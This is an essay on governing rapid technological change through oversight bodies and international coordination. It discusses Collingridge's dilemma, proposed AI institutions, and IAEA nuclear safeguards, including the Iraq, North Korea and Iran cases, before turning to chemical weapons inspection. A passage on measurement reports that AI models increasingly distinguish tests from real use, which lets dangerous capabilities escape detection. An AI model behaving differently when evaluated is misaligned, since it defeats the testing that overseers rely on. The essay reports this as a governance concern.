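# Oversight and International Coordination as Ways to Shape Rapid Technological Change

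## What it means to shape a technology instead of preventing it

A government can try to prevent a powerful new technology, leave it alone, or shape it. Prevention means trying to stop anyone from developing all or a defined part of the technology. Leaving it alone means adding no special rules and relying on the market and ordinary law. Shaping means letting the technology develop while using rules, inspection, funding and access to steer how people build and use it. This work usually falls to an oversight body, an organisation with a mandate to set or apply rules, examine those who build or use a technology, and respond to breaches. Because technologies cross borders, shaping them also tends to need international coordination, in which states align their rules, share information or check each other's conduct.

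British law on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the fertilising of human eggs outside the body, is a fairly pure case of shaping. The first IVF child was born in 1978. Britain later permitted research on human embryos under licence but banned experiments on embryos more than two weeks after fertilisation, according to the review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026). States chose prevention for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using them, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as medicine and research, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

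Courts ended up overseeing even the early internet, the standard example of a technology left alone. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that clogged thousands of machines, and prosecutors took him to court. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from his case that where formal governance is missing, oversight falls largely to judges, who apply existing criminal, contract or tort law.

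### Pauses and partial bans

Shaping a technology and preventing it can overlap, as research pauses show. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes two moratoria, one on early gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s and one on later studies that sought to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals. Both gave experts time to assess the danger, and the gene-splicing work then went ahead under tighter laboratory rules. A moratorium is a pause rather than prevention only if someone is responsible for answering a stated question and the answer can allow the work to resume.

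A ban can also shape a technology by prohibiting one use and leaving the others legal. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies can still use laser range finders and targeting lasers, but they must train soldiers to avoid blinding anyone with them. Surgeons and factories went on using lasers as before. According to a Red Cross statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, this was the second time states had outlawed a particularly cruel means of warfare before anyone used it in battle (the first was the exploding bullet, in 1868).

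### Dual-use technology and the price of a ban

The laser was an easy case because the forbidden design was distinct from the useful ones. This is less common with dual-use technologies, whose materials, tools or knowledge can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that AI systems that advance drug discovery can also reinvent dangerous chemicals. Banning the whole technology to prevent that harm would also mean losing its benefits for drug discovery.

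Parson's comparison of nuclear power with coal shows how large such a loss can be. The Chernobyl reactor fire of 1986 killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and one United Nations estimate projects about 4,000 later deaths from cancer, though other estimates vary widely. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010. Parson imagines the United States replacing all its coal plants with Soviet reactors, run the Soviet way, and calculates that the switch would save thousands of lives a year even with up to three Chernobyls annually. With three, the saving would be more than 11,000 lives on the 2004 figure, but only about 1,100 on the 2010 figure. The comparison counts deaths but not abandoned towns, and it assumes that coal is the alternative. A country that gave up reactors for wind power would lose much less. Still, refusing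 a technology can also cause deaths, and these are harder to see than deaths from an accident.

Banning only the harmful uses of a technology keeps more of its benefits than banning it entirely, and this sometimes works, as with the lasers. But a narrow ban costs more to enforce. When the harm depends on what people do with a general-purpose tool, the controls have to apply to its users, and Parson notes that monitoring then becomes more decentralised and more difficult.

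### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of why shaping a technology is hard. He argued that society can control a technology early on but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

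A technology's effects are hard to know early on because they depend on the products that embody it, how widely people adopt them, and how everyone then changes their behaviour. The technology later becomes hard to change, which Collingridge called entrenchment, because other technologies come to depend on it and firms, workers and customers acquire an interest in keeping it. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began cleaning them up.

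Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), find that the argument rests on three assumptions: that a technology has an early and a late phase, that knowledge of its effects comes late, and that the power to change it fades. All three can be challenged. Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early". Parson observes that a new machine often does harm in an old way. For example, if a novel engine emits familiar pollutants, regulators can predict what those will do. The power to change a technology doesn't always fade either. In Parson's account, civil aviation and nuclear power remained governable because the risks came from a limited number of facilities or standard designs, competent organisations ran them, and nobody seriously opposed strict safety control in principle.

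The good record of the past forty years is encouraging, but it comes mostly from technologies that are easier to understand and control than AI. Parson puts AI in a much less favourable group, technologies so loosely defined that a single name covers many activities with different risks. Knowledge and control are both weak for this group.

Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also stresses. He advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer those whose errors come to light quickly and cost little to correct, which meant choosing many small units over a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling list the projects he examined as examples of inflexibility, including high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, which had long lead times and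 high capital costs. Liebert and Schmidt worry that taking his criteria seriously could end the development of new technology altogether. Genus and Stirling object instead that he said little about how to identify the people a technology affects or how to give them real influence over decisions.

### Why standing institutions

Permanent oversight bodies address that gap. Collingridge's dilemma is most severe for a society that decides only once. A body that exists before the harm appears can collect evidence while the technology spreads, and will already have the staff and legal powers to act on it. It can also revise its decisions. Parson argues that controls imposed under deep uncertainty must be adjustable in strictness and scope as knowledge improves, and that technically competent bodies should therefore hold more of the authority. He presents this as a middle ground between regulation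 that looks ineffectual and calls for prohibition.

The same reasoning now appears in writing on AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Rules, like machines, can become entrenched, which is another reason to have a body that revises them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when harms cascade through connected systems, an intervention that would have worked when the evidence was thin may no longer work once the evidence is good.

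It is ironic to offer expert bodies as the answer to Collingridge, because he distrusted experts. He thought they tended to be optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their work. The institutional version of this problem is now called regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Parson wants to delegate more to experts but concedes that doing so raises hard questions about accountability and democratic legitimacy.

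### What such institutions do

Oversight bodies assess the science, set standards, license people or products, inspect, share benefits and respond to emergencies. Few do all of this. Ho and colleagues identify eight functions that international bodies might perform for AI and group them into four models:

- a **Commission on Frontier AI**, which would build expert agreement on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time;
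- an **Advanced AI Governance Organization**, which would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance;
- a **Frontier AI Collaborative**, which would develop or buy advanced systems and widen access to them;
- an **AI Safety Project**, which would give leading researchers the models and compute (computing power) they need for technical work on AI risks.

In *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos sort 49 proposals for new AI bodies, and the precedents behind them, into seven types.

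| Type in Maas and Villalobos | Existing example | Nearest model in Ho and colleagues | A common objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI | Experts still disagree about many AI risks |
| Political consensus and norm-setting | G7, G20 | No separate body | Broad membership yields weak agreements |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards come too slowly |
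| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance | States may refuse such intrusive oversight |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | None | The response may come too late |
| International joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | AI Safety Project | It may draw safety researchers away from AI companies |
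| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative | It may spread dangerous capabilities |

Ho and colleagues' scheme has no emergency service, which is a strange omission for a technology whose accidents could cross borders. The enforcement type in Maas and Villalobos's scheme includes bans and moratoria alongside licensing, export lists and inspection, so the same agency could shape a technology or prevent it, depending on its instructions.

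Another choice is how deeply an oversight body inspects. Ho and colleagues describe a range that starts with states reporting on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. Further along, an international body checks whether each country has adopted and enforced proper rules. At the far end, inspectors look for large data centres and go inside them. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to agree to it.

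Governments can also shape a technology without creating new bodies. A state can regulate alone and count on foreign companies to follow its rules, or governments can extend existing laws and organisations to cover the technology. Maas and Villalobos think recent trends push states towards the second approach, even though national leaders have called for a new international body for AI.

### What the money buys

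Spending on oversight pays mainly for people. One recent IPCC assessment required 234 scientists from 66 countries, who drew on about 14,000 papers. Arms control also needs trained inspectors. The United States set up an On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988, which later trained American inspectors and escorted Russian ones under START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Under that treaty, inspectors stayed at certain sites around the clock. Its successor, New START, dropped the practice, and Wasil and colleagues suggest cost as one possible reason.

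Governments have more trouble hiring experts when most of them work in industry. *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that by 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models tracked by Stanford University's AI index, and that government lawyers who took on technology firms found themselves "hopelessly outgunned". Legal powers also matter, because an agency that cannot demand records or enter a building learns only what the company chooses to tell it.

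Oversight also requires reliable measuring tools. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody has an equally dependable instrument for AI. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that testing had become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Spending on better measurement may improve oversight more than spending on additional rules.

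### The case for shaping, and two objections

The main argument for shaping a technology is that it keeps the benefits. It also gives more countries a reason to take part. *Silicon Sovereigns* cites a United Nations review of prominent international AI governance efforts, which found that seven wealthy states were party to all of them and more than a hundred states were party to none. Many developing countries fear missing out on AI more than they fear its misuse, and unlike a ban, a regime that shapes AI can offer them access in return for joining. Finally, people learn by operating a technology. Aviation, for example, grew safer partly because its engineers and regulators tracked small failures.

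Learning by doing assumes that mistakes will be survivable, and critics who think shaping is too weak start by questioning that assumption. Parson admits that letting controls lag and then catch up counts as success only if the delay doesn't lead to sudden or irreversible environmental collapse. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, warn that a single malign AI model could do enormous damage, and that one defection from an agreement might be enough to release it. They still favour adaptive governance over treating the issue as a choice between progress and doom. Others conclude that shaping is not enough, and some propose a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

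Critics on the opposite side think oversight slows technology needlessly. States outside the European Union have hesitated to pass AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation abroad. Some critics also object to the concentration of power. Maas and Villalobos report one critic's argument that central control over advanced AI would favour the leading companies and anyone willing to steal their models. Parson, though sympathetic to strict rules, concedes that nuclear power and aviation may be regulated more cautiously than necessary.

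### Five questions for every case

Both objections are claims about what institutions do in practice, so past cases can test them. Wasil and colleagues compared five security agreements by their purpose, powers, governance and breaches. Five slightly different questions suit a comparison that runs from reactors to gene laboratories:

1. **What was controlled?** It might be a material, a machine, an experiment, a sale or a particular use.
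2. **Who took part?** Absentees matter as much as members, because a free rider enjoys the benefit of others' restraint without bearing the cost.
3. **How was compliance checked?** The general term is verification, the gathering of evidence that a party is keeping its commitments, through declarations, inspections, measurement or monitoring.
4. **What happened to violators?**
5. **What became of the technology?** A regime could catch every cheat and still fail at shaping if the useful applications withered under it. It could also preside over a flourishing industry while the dangerous applications spread just as fast.

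## Nuclear energy: promotion in exchange for inspection

Nuclear energy is the classic dual-use technology because reactors and bombs use the same materials. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Enrichment plants raise that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons, and the same centrifuges can do both. A running reactor also turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel for use in new fuel or in a bomb.

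Since the 1950s governments have tried to spread reactors while watching these two steps. They set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to do both. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) examined the agency as one of the precedents for AI.

### From international ownership to a bargain

The first American proposal went much further than inspection. In March 1946 a group of advisers to the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, finished what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They thought inspection alone was hopeless, because if countries could lawfully run their own enrichment and plutonium plants, inspectors would have to find an illegal purpose behind legal work. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, and to license safer activities, such as research reactors, to individual countries. Any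 government that ran its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had picked as his negotiator, took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and wanted the great powers to give up their Security Council veto in such cases. The United States would surrender its bombs only once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed first, with controls later. It also refused to give up its veto or to let foreigners manage its mines and factories. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent.

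Gentler terms probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Americans were testing bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks. Despite American secrecy, the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower therefore proposed that governments give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would put it to use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. Suppliers mostly preferred to sell directly to customers, so it never became the fuel bank Eisenhower had described. Wasil and colleagues note that one of its main jobs became verifying that states do not build nuclear weapons.

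The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned this into a general bargain. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and can expect help with it. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate towards disarmament, the part of the bargain other members complain about most often. Any member can leave on three months' notice. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

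The treaty thus combines prevention and shaping. It forbids weapons to nearly every country and lets reactors spread under supervision.

### How inspectors check

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the IAEA uses to detect diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. They work in six steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear facilities, their designs and all the nuclear material in them.
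2. Plant operators keep accounts, much as a bank does. At the end of each period they add receipts to the opening stock, subtract shipments, and compare the result with what they actually measure. Specialists call any difference "material unaccounted for".
3. Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls, so that they need not measure everything again at each visit. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".
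4. Inspectors visit, count and weigh items, take samples, and compare the results with the state's declarations.
5. The Director General reports the findings to the agency's Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit. Thirteen hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the member states elect the other 22.
6. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it must report this to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The IAEA can do neither.

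The agency measures its task in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Some critics consider 8 kg too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (IAEA, 2025).

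Inspectors can easily account for the fuel at an ordinary power reactor because it arrives in large assemblies with serial numbers, which they can count. Accounting is much harder where plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid or sits in trays as a powder.

Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. At a plant of that size, measurements accurate to 1% leave a yearly uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If 80 kg is one standard deviation, the plant will show an apparent gain or loss larger than that about one year in three, even if no one has diverted any plutonium.

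An inspector who wants an alarm that goes off falsely only 5% of the time must set it at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. To have a 95% chance of setting off that alarm, a thief would have to take another 1.645 standard deviations on top:

2 × 1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is enough for about 33 bombs by the agency's measure. Closing the books every month, after 667 kg has passed through, lowers the smallest detectable loss to about 22 kg at the same 1% error. But this is still nearly three significant quantities, and a thief could take less than that each month. Repeated measurements also don't correct for an instrument that always reads slightly low.

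In 2003 Japan acknowledged a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg at its small Tokai reprocessing plant, about 3% of the plutonium the plant had handled over a quarter of a century. Officials later revised their estimates of how much had gone into waste or decayed, which explained most of the shortfall, and nobody has shown that any plutonium went missing. Nobody could have proved either way from the accounts alone, which is why the agency also relies on cameras, seals, design checks and inspectors who stay at such plants while they operate. The advisers of 1946 were right that a large national plutonium plant is very hard to clear of suspicion, but fortunately there are few such plants.

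### Iraq and the search for hidden plants

This accounting covers only what a state has declared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and always found the declared fuel in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and they found a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors had had no reason to enter. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to divert its safeguarded reactor fuel to build a bomb quickly.

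The agency's main fix was the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that states can choose to add to their existing inspection agreements. States that adopt it must declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacture and fuel research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations, usually on a day's notice. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, because a few microscopic particles can show that someone enriched uranium in a room years earlier.

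Membership is still incomplete. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 182 had full-scope agreements and 137 had also brought an Additional Protocol into force, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States*. The agency could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it had not finished looking for undeclared material. It drew no conclusion for 15 states with little or no nuclear material, which still use an old short-form agreement that exempts them from most checks.

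A clean annual report means different things for different countries. For most countries, the agency can confirm only that the nuclear material it knows about is where it should be. It could have said the same about Iraq in 1990, when Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons program.

### What inspection costs

In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency's head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, expected the workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power.

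The agency's regular budget for verification was around €150 million a year in the early 2020s, or roughly €115,000 per location, with voluntary contributions on top. By comparison, the two newest reactors at the Vogtle power station in the American state of Georgia cost more than $30 billion to build. Inspection costs very little compared with the industry it covers, yet member states allowed the agency's budget almost no real growth from the mid-1980s until 2003, even after the discovery in Iraq.

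### North Korea

In North Korea, the inspectors succeeded but the system still failed. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on one occasion. Within months, the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty.

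The Board referred the matter to the Security Council in 1993, and the Council did little more than urge North Korea to comply. In a 1994 deal with the United States, however, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production, monitored by inspectors, in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze held until 2002, when it collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

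The inspectors had raised the alarm about thirteen years before North Korea's first nuclear test. More intrusive inspection would have made little difference, because North Korea did not fear or want any of the responses enough to stop. In *Safeguards in 2025*, the IAEA still lists readiness to return to North Korea among its priorities.

### Iran before the strikes

An exiled opposition group, rather than the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors followed up and found violations, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. The sanctions led to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment and unusually close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and that Iran kept complying at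 first, as inspectors confirmed, but reduced its compliance as the sanctions tightened.

Iran reduced international monitoring in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In June 2022 it removed the surveillance equipment installed under the deal, and the IAEA later reported that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made since. After years of investigating uranium traces, the agency also concluded that three undeclared sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

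Still, inspectors kept valuable access to the declared enrichment plants. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. At 60%, the stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to that level.

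### Iran after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th. Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States joined the bombing on the 22nd. The inspectors stopped work and left the country by the end of the month.

| Period | What happened | What inspectors could check on the ground |
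|---|---|---|
| Late June 2025 | Inspectors withdrew for safety; Iran then suspended cooperation by law | Nothing |
| By November 2025 | A September agreement in Cairo let some inspections resume | Many of the undamaged facilities |
| From 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked again | Nothing |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Iran admitted inspectors to one site | The Bushehr nuclear power plant |
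| June to early September 2026 | Iran allowed no visits | Nothing |
| September to mid-November 2026 | Iran admitted inspectors to one site | The Bushehr nuclear power plant |

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. The least worrying is Bushehr, a power station whose fuel inspectors can count. The strikes of June 2025 left 13 of the facilities undamaged, so bomb damage cannot explain why Iran shut inspectors out of most of the undamaged sites other than Bushehr.

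For the rest, the agency has had to rely on commercial satellite pictures. These showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz in March 2026. They also showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying. In February 2026 the agency and Western governments believed that most of the highly enriched uranium had survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, but nobody had checked.

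The new plant at Isfahan is an even larger gap in the agency's oversight. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency admitted that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. By then the agency had gone 17 months without verifying a stockpile that it aims to check monthly.

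Iran blames the attacks for the halt in inspections. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports a November 2026 statement in which Iran argued that the United States, as a Board member, would learn whatever inspectors found and could use it to choose targets. Iran also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out and accused Iran of stonewalling.

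Iran's worry is plausible, since two countries bombed sites that Iran had opened to inspectors. But Iran had been restricting access since 2021, and the Board's complaint about undeclared sites dates from 2019. The United States had withdrawn from the 2015 deal before either. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running, and they also cut off the best source of information about the uranium.

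### The veto again

The Board was slow to respond. It is obliged to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but it repeatedly postponed doing so to give Iran time, as the four Western governments acknowledged in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to make the report on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained.

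The vote will probably change little. Russia and China, which can veto any Council action, had joined Iran in condemning the resolution, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged new measures unlikely. Both governments had allowed sanctions in 2006. Baruch had wanted to remove this veto, but the Soviet Union refused. The IAEA can establish that a state has broken its promises, but whether the state faces consequences depends on relations among the Council's five permanent members.

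Syria is a less discouraging case. The Board referred it to the Council in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007, but the Council took no action. Syria began to cooperate only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. In a statement on *Syria* (2026), the British diplomat Sonia Farrey praised the new authorities' "significant steps" on issues that had been open for fifteen years.

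### Nine nuclear-armed states

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 2026 there are nine: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. North Korea is the only country to have joined the NPT and then built a bomb, although Iraq and Libya tried.

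Meanwhile, the technology spread. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, which supply around 9% of the world's electricity. Where nuclear power has stalled, the main causes have been construction costs and public fear of accidents, and safeguards have played little part.

This is a good record, but it doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the treaty. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had every reason to pick an alarming number. Nobody knows how many nuclear powers there would have been without the NPT. At least three other explanations compete with it:

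- **Alliances.** The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan, South Korea and others with its own nuclear weapons, so they had less need of their own. It also leaned on them. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret weapons work, and both depended on American protection.
- **Cost and lack of motive.** A bomb programme takes years, money and rare skills, and most countries have no enemy that would justify it. Sweden worked on a bomb in the 1950s and gave it up in the 1960s.
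- **Limits on supply.** The countries that make nuclear equipment agreed, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to restrict what they sell.

Countries that never wanted a bomb gave up nothing by signing, so a simple comparison of members with non-members also overstates the treaty's effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by estimating how willing each country was to commit itself. They still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This statistical correction cannot settle the question, because it depends on measuring a government's intentions from the outside, but it makes it harder to dismiss the treaty as an agreement among countries that were already willing to forgo nuclear weapons.

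The explanations also overlap. South Korea is more likely to forgo nuclear weapons if inspectors can assure it that Japan isn't building them, and an American president who wants to restrain an ally can point to a promise the ally has signed. The treaty probably did more to keep hesitant governments from starting weapons programs than to stop determined ones.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

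Sharing nuclear technology may have undermined the effort to keep its use peaceful. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States.

Fuhrmann examined whether this was typical in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and compared the countries that received help with those that did not. Recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. He argues that civilian help trains people and supplies equipment, which makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable to a government that later feels endangered, even if it had no bad intentions when it signed.

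In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own aid. Much of that aid goes to uses such as cancer treatment and farming. But they found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from uranium mining to spent fuel) were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

One objection is that causation may run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has a strong reason to ask for civilian nuclear help, both for the skills and as cover. Researchers can control for wars, rivalries and wealth, but secret intentions are hard to measure.

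Another reply is that the type of help matters more than the amount. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig separated ordinary civilian assistance from "sensitive" assistance, meaning weapons designs, bomb-grade material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants. He found that sensitive assistance made a country more likely to acquire nuclear weapons and that ordinary assistance did not. If this is right, selling a power reactor is much less risky than selling a plant that separates plutonium.

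In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or obtain nuclear weapons. He argued that nuclear power gives a country more technical ability, but also attracts attention from foreign intelligence services and makes the country dependent on suppliers who can cut off its fuel.

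These findings conflict less than they seem to because the researchers measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind, including many from the years before the NPT required inspection of everything a member owned. Miller looked at countries with power reactors in operation or under construction. The evidence of a link to weapons proliferation is strong for enrichment and reprocessing technology but weak for ordinary power reactors. An agency that offers peaceful technology in return for inspection can therefore keep that bargain while withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology.

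Holding them back is hard because people also carry know-how with them. In the early 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan's weapons programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

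## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspectors and one without

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on two rare materials, enriched uranium and plutonium, but chemical and biological weapons have no equivalent. Chlorine disinfects drinking water but has also killed soldiers and civilians, and a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine could grow them for a weapon. Governments therefore banned chemicals and biological agents only when they are intended for weapons, and left civilian industries free to use them for other purposes.

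Separate treaties ban biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997. Their prohibitions are worded alike, and nearly every country has joined both, but only the CWC has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Comparing the two is about as close as arms control comes to an experiment on inspection, although a flawed one, because the technologies also differ.

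### A ban based on purpose

Under the CWC's general-purpose criterion, every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner has a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. A waterworks, for example, can legally hold chlorine to treat water, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon.

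The rule also covers poisons that diplomats didn't have in mind when they wrote the treaty. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog, had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The treaty doesn't list epibatidine, but the head of the OPCW said in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical used to kill is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

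Inspectors cannot observe what a chemical is meant for, however, so the treaty also sorts chemicals into three schedules, based on how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them. A fourth category covers most other organic chemicals, because some of the plants that make them could switch to making weapons. Each category has its own yearly thresholds.

| Category | What it contains | States must declare plants above | Routine inspections above |
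|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Agents with almost no civilian use, such as sarin | Almost any amount (laboratories making under 100 g are exempt) | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with limited commercial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
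| Other organic chemicals | Much of the rest of the industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | 200 tonnes |

No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, even for research or medicine.

### Inspecting private factories

Most of the plants belong to private companies. More than 80 countries have plants subject to inspection, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015). Inspectors give two to five days' notice. They compare the plant's records with the government's declaration, walk through the site and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They may also ask for samples. Under an arrangement negotiators called "managed access", companies can cover equipment or withhold papers unrelated to the treaty, as long as they answer the inspectors' questions in another way.

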